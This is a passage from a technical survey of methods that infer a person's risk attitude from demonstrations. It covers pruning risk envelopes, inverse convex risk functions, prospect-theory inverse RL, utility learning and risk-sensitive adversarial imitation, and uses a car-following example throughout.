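The full algorithm starts with the set of all distributions over the outcomes. For each demonstration, it solves the linear program and removes the distributions outside the half-space. The program then searches only the remaining distributions, which tends to make later half-spaces tighter. The algorithm handles demonstrations one at a time, so it can update its estimate while the person is still driving.

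With more than two outcomes, the learner needs demonstrations from different situations. Suppose the leader brakes mildly with probability 0.1, which adds $(10-u)^2/2$ to the follower's cost, and brakes hard with probability 0.05, which adds $(10-u)^2$. Under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ she weighs mild braking at 0.4 and hard braking at 0.2, and her gap is again 8.75 metres. The learner's cut is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{mild}} + v_{\text{hard}} \le 0.4.$$

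A thousand more gaps on the same road would only repeat this cut, which does not rule out a driver who puts a weight of 0.4 on hard braking and none on mild braking.

On a wet road, hard braking adds 1.5 times as much to her cost as before. The learner predicts a gap of 9.17 metres from the worst distribution it hasn't ruled out, which puts 0.4 on hard braking, but she keeps a gap of 9 metres. This demonstration gives a second cut, $\tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{mild}} + 1.5\,v_{\text{hard}} \le 0.5$, and the two lines cross at her true weights, 0.4 for mild braking and 0.2 for hard braking. The learner now predicts her gap correctly on both roads, although its set still contains distributions that hers doesn't, such as one with 0.8 on mild braking and nothing on hard braking.

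The learner removes only distributions that her behaviour contradicts, so its set always contains her true envelope. Majumdar and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. It is conservative in that the learner starts from the worst case and relaxes as evidence arrives. Before it sees any demonstration, it predicts that the follower will keep 9.5 metres. But a robot that acts on this prediction isn't necessarily safer. If it overestimates her caution, it may cut in front of her, wrongly expecting her to drop back.

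### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Majumdar and colleagues left open whether the pruned set eventually predicts the demonstrator correctly. Singh and colleagues proved that it does, under conditions that they themselves call restrictive:

- Under each outcome, the cost is strictly convex in the action, changes continuously with the state, and stays below any given level only on a bounded set of actions.
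- The learner sees infinitely many demonstrations, and their states come arbitrarily close to every state in some convex, closed and bounded region.
- Every demonstration is exactly optimal for the demonstrator's envelope.

Let $\mathcal{P}_\infty$ be the set that remains after all the cuts. A person with envelope $\mathcal{P}_\infty$ and a person with the true envelope $\mathcal{P}$ choose the same action at every state in the region.

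The main step of the proof shows that each cut makes the learner reproduce the demonstration that caused it. The distribution that solves the linear program stays in the set, because the cut passes through it. At the demonstrator's action, it has the highest expected cost of any distribution left in the set. Her action is also the best response to that distribution, because the derivative of the expected cost is zero there and costs are convex. Any other action would cost more under this distribution, and therefore more under the worst distribution in the set, so the learner predicts the action she took. The result extends by continuity to states she never visited, because there are demonstrations arbitrarily close to them.

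Strict convexity matters because it rules out ties. Without it, the learner might predict one of two equally good actions while she takes the other. Convexity also excludes some ordinary choices. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two is to hit it, so her cost is not convex in the steering. For such costs, Singh and colleagues leave convergence as an open problem, though the pruned set still contains the true envelope. (The following-distance example itself falls just outside the theorem, because lost time grows in a straight line with the gap. The direct calculation shows that the method works there anyway.)

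The theorem covers actions within the demonstrated region. It can't cover the risk envelope, because two different envelopes can produce identical choices everywhere in that region, as the risk-neutral follower shows. It also gives no convergence rate, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many demonstrations are enough.

Singh and colleagues test this in simulation. The system has ten state variables, five controls and three possible outcomes, each with its own randomly generated linear dynamics. The cost is quadratic and known to the learner. The true envelope is a random polygon inside the triangle of all distributions over the three outcomes. After about 20 demonstrations, the pruned set was close to the true polygon. The error in predicted actions, measured on 30 separate test demonstrations, had fallen steeply after the first 10 training demonstrations.

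The test is favourable to the method. A distribution over three outcomes has only two free numbers, while five controls give five stationarity equations, so a single demonstration will normally identify $\bar v$ exactly. A driver with one pedal and a dozen possible outcomes to consider would reveal much less per demonstration. The simulated expert also made no mistakes, and its costs met the theorem's convexity condition.

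### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the learner has to infer the costs as well. Singh and colleagues write the cost as the weighted sum of features from the standard IRL model, with weights $c_h$ that are non-negative and sum to one. Under a distribution $v$, the expected cost is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{h} v_j\, c_h\, \phi_h^{[j]}(x,u),$$

where $\phi_h^{[j]}$ is the value of feature $h$ under outcome $j$. Both $v_j$ and $c_h$ are now unknown, and because they multiply each other the program is no longer linear. The remedy is to treat each product as one unknown, $z_{jh} = v_j c_h$. The program is linear in these new variables, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. The learner then prunes in the larger space of tables $z$ and ends with a polytope $\mathcal{P}_z$. The expected cost of an action is now the same double sum with $z_{jh}$ in place of $v_j c_h$. To predict her choice, the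 learner finds the action whose expected cost is lowest under the worst table left in $\mathcal{P}_z$. At no point does it need to separate the costs from the probabilities.

Singh and colleagues give two reasons to separate the cost weights from the risk envelope. First, the polytope $\mathcal{P}_z$ may have very many corners, which makes prediction slow, while the envelope has fewer dimensions. Second, a learner that knows the two parts can reuse one when the other changes, for instance when the same driver has a new task. Separating them looks easy because the probabilities and the weights each sum to one. Summing $z_{jh}$ over outcomes $j$ therefore gives the weight $c_h$, and summing over features $h$ gives the probability $v_j$. The learner does this at every corner of $\mathcal{P}_z$ and collects the results.

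A table of products has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other row. The linear program can't impose this condition because the set of rank-one tables isn't convex, so it also allows tables that aren't products. In the follower example, the two features are lost time, $u$, and closeness, which is $(10-u)^2$ if the leader brakes and zero otherwise. The follower's true weights are 0.5 each, and at 8.75 metres she puts 0.4 on the leader braking. The first table below uses these values. The second is not a table of products, but the linear program allows it.

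| | Lost time (true table) | Closeness (true table) | Sum | Lost time (false table) | Closeness (false table) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Braking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both tables make a gap of 8.75 metres stationary, because that condition involves only the total for lost time, 0.5, and the entry for closeness under braking, 0.2, which are the same in both. But the false table describes someone who minds lost time only when the leader doesn't brake, which no single cost function can represent. Its sums give the right cost weights but a braking probability of 0.2. A learner that used those sums would predict a gap of 7.5 metres, contradicting the demonstration it learned from. After this one demonstration, some corners of the remaining polytope are mismatched in the same way.

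Singh and colleagues acknowledge that exact recovery isn't guaranteed, and they suggest two checks. The recovery is probably accurate if the weight estimates from the different corners cluster tightly, and it is a further good sign if each corner is close to a rank-one table. The second check is more stringent, because the false table above has exactly the right cost weights and would fall in the middle of a tight cluster. Only its rank shows that it is false.

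They tested joint recovery on the same simulated system, with three quadratic features and randomly drawn weights. With 200 demonstrations, the weight estimates gathered near the true values and the recovered envelope approximated the true one. The known-cost test needed about a tenth as many demonstrations. Part of the reason is that three outcomes and three features make nine products with eight free numbers, which five stationarity equations can no longer determine all at once. Because the test used one noiseless system, it shows that the method can work but not how often the missing rank condition causes problems.

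Another approach avoids the products by inferring the costs first. For a moment after the leader moves, nothing is uncertain, so the follower's actions depend only on her costs. In their driving study, Majumdar and colleagues inferred the costs from those moments with an ordinary risk-neutral method, then held them fixed while they pruned the envelope.

### Mistakes, changes of mind and missing features

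Each cut is permanent, which makes the algorithm fragile. In the gap example, the inferred upper bound on the weight of braking is the lowest that any single demonstration implies. Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 8.75 metres in a hundred demonstrations but once, while distracted, drifts to 5. The lapse gives the cut $v \le 0.1$. The learner then predicts 5 metres, and the other hundred demonstrations can't restore the weights it removed.

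A genuine change of attitude causes the same trouble. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who begins risk-averse and becomes risk-neutral, but whom their learner would still treat as risk-averse. With the follower, the learner instead misses a change towards more caution. If she relaxes from 8.75 metres to 5, the new cut is tighter and the learner can follow the change. If a fright makes her move from 5 metres to 8.75, the learner has already ruled out the weights that would explain her new gap. Which kind of change the learner misses depends on the costs. In a game that also penalises falling far behind, a driver with a very long gap can lose more when the leader speeds up than when it brakes, so a long gap can rule out low weights on braking as well as high ones.

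The 2017 paper listed outliers and changes of policy as future work. Singh and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrations, such as those of a noisy driver, in their multi-step decision model by replacing pruning with a maximum-likelihood fit. They acknowledge that this gives up both the guarantee of containing the true envelope and the convergence theorem.

A missing feature can distort the envelope as well as the costs. If the follower dislikes being seen to brake and no feature covers that, the learner has to explain her behaviour with the weights and probabilities it has, so some of her vanity will appear in the envelope as caution. Singh and colleagues reply that most work in IRL chooses features by hand, and that in their driving game predictions on new data supported the choice. Better predictions support the features and the envelope together, but they don't show that either is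 right on its own. For larger problems, Singh and colleagues propose building the envelope into neural networks that learn the cost features.

The list of outcomes raises a similar problem. A driver may prepare for something that isn't on the list, such as the leader braking harder than it ever actually does. Majumdar and colleagues suspected that one very cautious participant did this, and suggested adding imaginary outcomes to the list. Continuous uncertainty doesn't fit in a finite list. Singh and colleagues suggest using the envelope for a few broad possibilities, such as whether the leader brakes or accelerates, and an ordinary continuous model for the details within each.

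When the probabilities change, the inferred envelope can lead to worse predictions than risk-neutral IRL. The representation theorem describes an envelope by ratios to the true probabilities, but Singh and colleagues infer the products of these ratios and the probabilities. This loses nothing as long as the probabilities stay the same. When they change, the learner has to choose whether to carry over the products or the ratios. From the follower's gap at $p = 0.1$, it has inferred that her weight on braking is at most 0.4. If it keeps that ceiling on a road with $p = 0.25$, it predicts a gap of 8.75 metres, but she keeps 9.5. The risk-neutral learner predicts this gap correctly, even with the wrong cost, $k = 8$. If the learner instead carries over the ratio, a ceiling of four times the true probability, it also predicts 9.5 metres and, unlike the risk-neutral learner, stays correct at every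 higher probability.

Carrying over the ratio is correct for a driver who uses CVaR, but would be wrong for one who believes that leaders may brake up to 40% of the time whatever the road is really like. The learner can't distinguish these drivers from one gap, but it could if it also observed a gap on a second road.

### Starting from a reference risk function

A related method appeared in finance a year before the first driving paper. Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, starts from an investor's past portfolios and looks for a risk function under which each was the best choice available. The investor's losses in each outcome are known amounts of money, so there are no costs to infer. Majumdar and colleagues' claim to be the first to infer costs and a general risk measure together therefore stands.

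Li treats a choice as a large number of comparisons. He and Delage had earlier inferred risk measures from people's stated preferences between pairs of losses. Someone who picks one portfolio from a continuous range has preferred it to infinitely many others, and the pairwise method can't handle infinitely many comparisons.

His assumptions are weaker than coherence. The risk function has to be monotone and convex, where convexity means that a blend of two positions is no riskier than the same blend of their risks. Translation invariance is optional, and so is the requirement that only the distribution of losses matters. Positive homogeneity is absent, so an investor may grow more cautious as the stakes rise. When translation invariance does hold, these functions have the form

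$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[Z] - \rho^*(q)\right\},$$

where $\rho^*(q)$ is a penalty on the distribution $q$. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

This class is so wide that it leaves far too many candidates, so Li chooses among them with a reference risk function, which might be an adviser's first guess at the client's attitude. Among the functions that make all the observed choices optimal, the program searches for the one whose largest difference from the reference, over all possible losses, is smallest. He proves that this search over functions needs only finitely many dimensions, because some best solution depends only on its values at a finite set of losses: those of the observed choices, those in any compared pairs, and a few that come from the reference.

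The search then becomes a convex program, provided that the loss in each outcome is convex in the decision and the reference belongs to a broad family that includes the expected value, CVaR and spectral measures. Li also proves that this program can be solved in polynomial time if the investor's own problem can be when the risk function is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and if there is a fast way to check whether a distribution belongs to the reference's envelope. Inferring the risk function is then about as tractable as planning without risk aversion. The same result holds for risk functions that depend only on the distribution of losses, if all outcomes are equally likely. Li extends it to unequal probabilities by splitting likely outcomes into equal parts, and then shows how to keep the program from growing with the number of parts.

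In his portfolio example, a client tells a fund manager to put 20% weight on the average loss and 80% on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$. This spectral measure is the reference. The client's true attitude, which the manager doesn't know, follows an exponential curve and isn't coherent. With two assets and two equally likely outcomes, the inferred function keeps the reference's slopes for large gains and losses and bends in the middle to account for the portfolio the client chose.

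The bend follows from how the program measures distance, which keeps its solution within a fixed amount of the reference however large the losses become. The gap between two different coherent measures widens without limit as losses grow, so the program can't turn a coherent reference into a different coherent measure. If the adviser guesses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the client really uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, a finite record of choices will correct the guess for losses of ordinary size, but the fitted function will rank options with very large losses almost as the guess did.

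Pruning instead extrapolates by positive homogeneity, which means assuming that a person is exactly as cautious about a catastrophe as about the same gamble at a thousandth of the size. In both methods, the inferred attitude to a disaster the demonstrator has never faced comes mainly from an assumption, which is the adviser's guess in Li's program and an axiom in pruning. Both methods also require every observed choice to be exactly optimal, so Li's program handles an investor who once made a careless trade no better than pruning does.

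## Inferring a utility or value function instead

A utility function models a person's caution through how she values outcomes, rather than through how she weights their probabilities, as a risk envelope does. If her utility curve gets steeper as outcomes get worse, she will accept a worse average outcome to avoid a gamble, even if she doesn't distort the probabilities. Her caution can also grow faster than the stakes, which positive homogeneity rules out.

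Two methods infer a utility or value curve from sequential behaviour. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) applies the curve at every step, while Lazzati and Metelli apply it once, to the total reward. Both methods use rewards, so higher numbers are better. Both assume the reward function is known and infer only the curve.

### A curve applied at every step

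Ratliff and Mazumdar model the demonstrator as someone who learned by trial and error, through a procedure called Q-learning. She keeps an estimate $Q(x,u)$ of what each action $u$ is worth in each state $x$. After each step she compares the estimate with the reward she received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The difference is her surprise:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u).$$

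An ordinary Q-learner moves the estimate by a small fraction $\eta$ of $y$. The risk-sensitive demonstrator first passes the surprise through a value function $v$, so the estimate moves by $\eta\, v(y)$. If $v$ makes disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises, uncertain actions end up with lower estimates. The estimates settle at the values $Q^*$ for which $v(y)$ averages zero for every action in every state. (The general model allows an average other than zero, but all the examples use zero.)

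The main candidate for $v$ comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+\, y^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > 0,\\ -k_-\,(-y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le 0.\end{cases}$$

A ratio $k_-/k_+$ above 1 means losses weigh more than equal gains. Exponents below 1, which experiments on one-off choices usually find, describe a person who is cautious about gains and inclined to gamble over losses.

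This model can reproduce the follower's caution with both exponents equal to 1. Suppose disappointments count six times as much as pleasant surprises. When the leader brakes with probability 0.1, the follower gives braking a weight of $0.6/(0.6+0.9) = 0.4$, the same as under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, and keeps the same gap of 8.75 metres. When the probability is 0.25, her weight is two thirds and her gap is 9.25 metres, against 9.5 under CVaR. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that their model can mimic distorted probabilities when there are two outcomes. With exponents of 1 and $k_- \ge k_+$, the valuation is a coherent risk measure, so the two approaches overlap.

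Value functions and coherent risk measures no longer agree once the value function is curved. Ratliff and Mazumdar describe their valuations as convex risk measures, but this requires a concave $v$, and the prospect-theory value function is convex for losses. Take $k_+ = k_- = 1$, exponents of one half, and three equally likely outcomes. A gamble with rewards of $-4$, 1 and 1 is worth 0 to someone with this value function, because $-2+1+1=0$. A gamble with rewards of 1, $-4$ and 1 is also worth 0. Half of each gives $-1.5$, $-1.5$ and 1, which is worth $-1$. She values the combination less than either gamble alone, so no coherent risk measure can describe her.

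When its exponents are below 1, the prospect curve is also infinitely steep at zero, which causes problems for numerical methods. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift it slightly so that the slope at zero is finite, and call the result the ℓ-prospect function. They prove that Q-learning converges for this curve whenever rewards are bounded, and for an exponential curve if its curvature is small enough. An earlier theorem required the slope to stay between two fixed positive limits everywhere, which excluded both curves.

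### Fitting the curve to observed choices

The learner assumes that the demonstrator chooses by the Boltzmann model, using the values $Q^*$ that her curve produces. Let $\theta$ stand for the curve's parameters and $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ for the probability of action $u$ that they imply. The learner looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{x,u} w(x,u)\,\log \pi_\theta(u \mid x),$$

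where $w(x,u)$ is the share of observations in which she took $u$ in state $x$. This is a maximum-likelihood fit.

Improving the parameters requires the derivative of each $Q^*$ value with respect to them. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this derivative exists for almost all parameter values and solves an equation much like the one for $Q^*$, so repeated substitution finds both. Each step of the algorithm computes $Q^*$ and its derivative for the current curve, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss isn't convex and the search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Ratliff and Mazumdar ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

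Their first test was a grid world, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven directions with probability 0.01. Most squares gave a reward of 0.1, some gave a penalty of 0.1, and two kinds of final square gave 1 or $-1$. Simulated demonstrators with different curves took five characteristic routes, ranging from gambling for gains to staying well away from losses.

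The table gives the average distance between the learned policy and the true one. A distance of 0.015 means that the learned policy puts 1.5% of its probability on the wrong actions. The middle column covers demonstrators whose curve had the same form as the learner's, with 1,000 trajectories each. The last column covers one demonstrator with a prospect curve and 10,000 trajectories.

| Curve the learner fits | Demonstrators with the same form | Demonstrator with a prospect curve |
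|---|---|---|
| Prospect | 0.015 to 0.047 | 0.015 |
| ℓ-prospect | 0.010 to 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Exponential | 0.0003 to 0.0022 | 0.054 |

The exponential curve has one parameter and was the easiest to recover, but it bends the same way everywhere, so it fitted the prospect demonstrator worst. Even so, the learned policy's most likely route matched the demonstrator's. When Ratliff and Mazumdar varied the amount of data for an exponential demonstrator, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, close to the rate that their theory gives for each state.

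The second test modelled a ride-sharing passenger who either accepts the current fare or waits. The state is the time and the surge multiplier on the fare (1, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2). Waiting carries a small penalty, satisfaction with the ride falls as time passes, and at the end the passenger must take the ride at whatever the fare is. Ratliff and Mazumdar took travel times and prices from Uber data for one route in Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m. A normal fare had an 88% chance of still being normal three minutes later, while a fare at the highest multiplier had a 55% chance of staying there.

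The learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average errors of about 0.01 for prospect passengers and 0.001 for exponential ones. Passengers who weighed losses more heavily were more likely to ride at once, which makes sense when waiting steadily lowers satisfaction. The paper contradicts itself on risk aversion. Cautious passengers were more likely to ride according to the text, but less likely according to the caption of the matching plot. The price data were real, but the passengers were simulated, so the example is not evidence that people choose this way.

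### A curve applied to the total

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ maximises the expected utility of everything she earns over $H$ steps:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[U\!\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right)\right].$$

Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The utility $U$ can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$. A linear $U$ gives ordinary risk-neutral IRL, and a concave $U$ describes a risk-averse person. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility justifies using a utility function because choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over total rewards.

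This rule can produce the behaviour in the earlier example, where the choice is between a certain 50 euros and a gamble on 150. Suppose the gamble wins half the time and utility is the square root of total money. With nothing in hand, the certain 50 has an expected utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12, so she plays safe. With 1,000 euros in hand, the safe option has an expected utility of 32.40 and the gamble 32.77, so she gambles. Someone who applied a coherent risk measure afresh at the moment of choice couldn't switch in this way, because translation invariance makes the money in hand irrelevant.

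Ratliff and Mazumdar's demonstrator also chooses actions based only on the current state, and Lazzati and Metelli criticize the model for this. They construct a four-step problem, with utilities between 0 and 4, in which the best policy that ignores past earnings is worth 0.5 less than the best policy overall.

### How much one environment reveals

Even with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy and the environment, the learner usually can't identify her utility function. It can only find the set of all utility functions under which her policy would be optimal, which Lazzati and Metelli call the feasible set.

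In one of their examples, she picks an action that leads to a total of 2, 1.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The alternative leads to 1.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Since $U(2) = 2$, her choice implies only that

$$U(1.5) \le \frac{2 + 2U(1)}{3}.$$

This rules out risk neutrality, because a straight line would put $U(1.5)$ at 1.5 and the limit at 1.33. Many other curves are still possible.

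The leftover uncertainty matters for prediction. Suppose she prefers equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to equal chances of 0.25 and 0.75. Lazzati and Metelli give two utility curves that explain this choice, both with $U(0.25) = 0.01$ and $U(1) = 1.99$. The first sets $U(0.75)$ at 0.02 and the second at 0.99. The curves make different predictions if the alternative becomes a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. Under the first, the new alternative is worth 0.597 and her original choice 0.505, so she should switch. Under the second, her original choice is worth 0.7475 and the new alternative is still worth 0.597, so she should stay. They prove that feasible curves can also make different predictions when the rewards change, and that a policy almost optimal for one feasible curve can be far from optimal for another. Demonstrations from several environments shrink the set of feasible curves.

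### Two algorithms with guarantees

Both of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms rely on a measure of how badly a utility function $U$ fits, which they call its non-compatibility. It is the difference between the best possible expected utility under $U$ and the expected utility of the demonstrator's policy. It is zero for every utility function in the feasible set.

To compute it, the learner has to keep the running total of rewards in the state. This can make the number of states grow exponentially, so Lazzati and Metelli round every reward to a grid with spacing $\epsilon_0$. An environment with $S$ states then has roughly $SH/\epsilon_0$ combinations of state and running total, which ordinary dynamic programming can handle.

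CATY-UL tests a proposed utility function. It estimates the demonstrator's expected utility from her trajectories and computes the best achievable value from a learned model of the environment. It accepts the function if her shortfall from the best value, summed over all $N$ environments, is at most a threshold $\Delta$. To test a single function with tolerance $\epsilon$, it needs about $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations per environment, ignoring constants and logarithms. It must also be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state. Under these conditions, the result is correct with high probability unless the true total shortfall is within $\epsilon$ of $\Delta$.

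TRACTOR-UL constructs a utility curve. It starts from any increasing function, computes the best policy for it, and compares how often that policy and the demonstrator reach each total. It lowers the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often than she does, and raises the utility of totals that she reaches more often. After each change, it replaces the result with the nearest increasing function whose slope stays below a limit $L$. It returns the average of all the curves. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this average has a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ with high probability, if the slope of her true curve also stays below $L$ and the number of iterations is on the order of $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$. The guarantee concerns fit to the demonstrations, so the curve may still differ greatly from hers.

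### Fifteen people and a money game

Lazzati and Metelli tested the model on 15 members of their laboratory. In an imaginary five-step game with four levels, a player could stay for a fixed sum, try to climb, or take double the sum at a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. Trying to climb earned nothing and succeeded one time in three. Staying earned 30 euros a step at the second level, where everyone started, and 500 at the top. The participants knew all the rules and said what they would do at various levels and steps, with various amounts already won.

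Ten of the 15 participants changed their action depending on how much they had won, which a model based only on the current state can't reproduce. But the questions explicitly varied the winnings, which may have suggested that they should matter. Expected utility also isn't the only possible explanation, since a person who applied CVaR to her final total could take her winnings into account too.

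A second analysis compared four utility functions by the share of the best expected utility that each participant gave up. The average was 28% for a straight line, 13% for a square root and 45% for a square. Lazzati and Metelli take the square root's advantage over the straight line as evidence for their model, but the measure favours the square root even when risk plays no part. In a game without chance, someone who earned 72% of the best possible total would give up 28%, 15% and 48% of the best utility under the same three functions.

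The fourth curve was a personal utility function, built by asking each participant what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as various certain sums. These personal curves fitted people's play with an average loss of 22%, worse than using one square root for everybody. This counts against the idea that a utility function captures a risk attitude that carries over between tasks, since curves from single decisions fitted five-step ones poorly. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their one-step utility to longer problems, and that the square root may be overfitted to this game. All four curves fitted two participants' choices almost perfectly.

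### Distorted probabilities or curved outcomes

Singh and colleagues object to formulas chosen in advance, and they make the same criticism of Ratliff and Mazumdar, who fix both the form of the utility function and the risk measure before seeing any behaviour. The grid-world results partly support this objection, because the error more than tripled when the learner fitted an exponential curve to a prospect demonstrator. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar effect for a learner that infers rewards from pairwise comparisons of a robot's movements among simulated pedestrians. The learner recovered better rewards when it assumed the theory that the simulated teacher followed, whether expected utility or prospect theory.

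Lazzati and Metelli partly answer the objection. Their utility curve can take any increasing shape within the slope limit, so nobody has to choose a formula for it. But their method still assumes from the start that the demonstrator maximises expected utility. Methods that use coherent risk measures likewise assume the four axioms, though these allow many attitudes to risk.

Singh and colleagues also object that Ratliff and Mazumdar's method, like other maximum-entropy methods, must solve a full planning problem at each gradient step. They avoid this by assuming that the demonstrator plans only a short way ahead and then replans. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, still solves a planning problem in every environment at every iteration. For one five-step environment with $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, their bound is hundreds of millions of iterations, ignoring constant factors, though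 their own runs used 70. They do prove that the computation succeeds for general Markov decision processes, whereas Majumdar and colleagues and Singh and colleagues use a more restricted model in which random disturbances don't depend on the state or action.

Ratliff and Mazumdar also argue that their parameters are easier to read. From a ratio $k_-/k_+$ of 6, a regulator can see that a disappointment weighs six times as much as an equal pleasant surprise, whereas an envelope is a region in a space of probability distributions. The argument would be stronger if they had shown that their method recovers these parameters. They report that the exponential learner found the true curve, but for the prospect forms they show only that the policies match, and different parameters might produce the same match.

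They also object that Majumdar and colleagues don't separate the reward from the decision-making model. The criticism is fair for the algorithm that infers products of cost weights and probabilities, but less so for the driving study, which inferred the costs first. Neither utility method solves this problem, since both take the reward as given. Lazzati and Metelli leave the joint inference of reward and utility to future work.

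Each approach can represent choices that the other can't, so the disagreement isn't only about convenience. No utility function can represent people's choices between Ellsberg's urns, as Singh and colleagues point out. Bets on red and black have the same two prizes, so the utility curve between the prizes cancels out of the comparison and can't explain why people prefer the known urn for both colours. An envelope can explain this preference, as the earlier example showed.

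For the reverse example, suppose someone declines to pay 1.20 to insure against a 10% chance of losing 10, but pays 12 to insure against a 10% chance of losing 100. Let a loss of $z$ have disutility $z + z^2/100$. The small premium has a disutility of 1.21 and the small risk an expected disutility of 1.10, so she goes uninsured. The large premium has a disutility of 13.44 and the large risk an expected disutility of 20, so she insures. Under a coherent risk measure she would have to decide the same way both times, because the second choice is the first with every amount multiplied by ten.

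Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that a utility function with even slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistically extreme risk aversion over large ones.

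## Matching the expert's worst outcomes without inferring a risk measure

A robot that has to drive as safely as a person may not need to know why she is cautious. The follower's gap of 8.75 metres fits a driver who uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, a risk-neutral driver who minds closeness four times as much, or a driver who counts each disappointment six times. A learner that keeps 8.75 metres on the same road is as careful as she is under all three explanations. Imitation learning relies on this by searching for a policy that behaves like the demonstrator's without inferring her reasons. The difficulty is defining "behaves like" so that it covers rare disasters as well as ordinary trips.

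The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) explain in *RAIL* that its main weakness is learning each step separately, so a small mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. They build instead on a method that compares behaviour over whole trajectories.

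### Copying how often each state and action occurs

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is the learner's policy, which acts in a simulator and produces pairs of states and actions. The other, the discriminator, receives these pairs mixed with the expert's and gives each a number $D(x,u)$ between 0 and 1. It learns to give high numbers to the learner's pairs and low numbers to the expert's. The policy then treats $\log D$ as a cost and changes to reduce its total, which moves it towards pairs that look like the expert's. The two networks take turns to improve on the objective

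$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(x,u)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(x,u))] - H(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\pi_E$ is the expert's, and $H$ favours policies that keep some randomness.

Let the occupancy measure $d_\pi(x,u)$ be how often a policy $\pi$ visits state $x$ and takes action $u$ there, with later visits discounted. For a learner $\pi$ and an expert $\pi_E$, the best discriminator is $D = d_\pi/(d_\pi + d_{\pi_E})$. If the learner brakes hard at some spot three times as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.75 there and the cost is $-0.29$. Where the learner does something a third as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.25 and the cost is $-1.39$. The learner therefore does less of the first and more of the second. Once the frequencies are equal, $D$ is one half everywhere and the learner has no reason to change.

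A policy that matches the expert's state-action visit frequencies also matches the expert's expected total cost, which is the sum, over all states and actions, of visit frequency times cost. This holds for every cost function, so we don't need to know the expert's.

### Equal visits, unequal tails

CVaR doesn't decompose in this way, because it also depends on which costs fall in the same trip. Suppose a driver passes two junctions, and at each one merging early costs 0 and merging late costs 10. She merges late exactly once per trip, at a junction she picks at random, so every trip costs 10. A learner without memory can match her frequencies by merging late half the time at each junction. Its trips also cost 10 on average, but a quarter of them cost 20. At $\alpha = 0.25$, its CVaR is 20 and hers is 10.

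The example depends on her remembering the first junction. If her choices depended only on the current state, her frequencies would determine her policy, and matching them exactly would reproduce her worst trips too. But a learner with limited data never matches them exactly. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that a small mismatch can leave a much larger gap in CVaR.

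They measure the mismatch by Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving a probability of 0.01 by 100 units counts as 1. If the expert's and the learner's visit frequencies are within $\delta$ of each other, the gap in CVaR can still be $\delta/\alpha$ or more. The proof first shows that if two policies' distributions over whole trajectories are within $\delta$, their visit frequencies are too. The largest CVaR gap between policies with close visit frequencies is therefore at least the largest gap between policies with close trajectory distributions, which is $\delta/\alpha$ by an earlier theorem on risk measures.

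The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because CVaR averages over only the worst $\alpha$ fraction of trips. Suppose all the expert's trips cost 0, and so do the learner's, except for one in a hundred that costs 100. Their average costs differ by only 1. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the bad trips make up a fifth of the tail, so the CVaRs differ by 20, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ they differ by 100. The theorem describes a worst case, so a particular GAIL policy may do much better, but matching the expert's frequencies closely doesn't guarantee safety.

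### Adding a penalty for the tail

Santara and colleagues had already looked for such gaps on standard simulated robots, using experts that other researchers had trained on the tasks' built-in rewards. On Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Humanoid, they plotted the costs of 250 trajectories and found that the cost distributions had heavier tails for GAIL's policies than for the experts. They interpreted the high-cost trajectories as catastrophic failures, which would make GAIL unreliable for driving or surgery.

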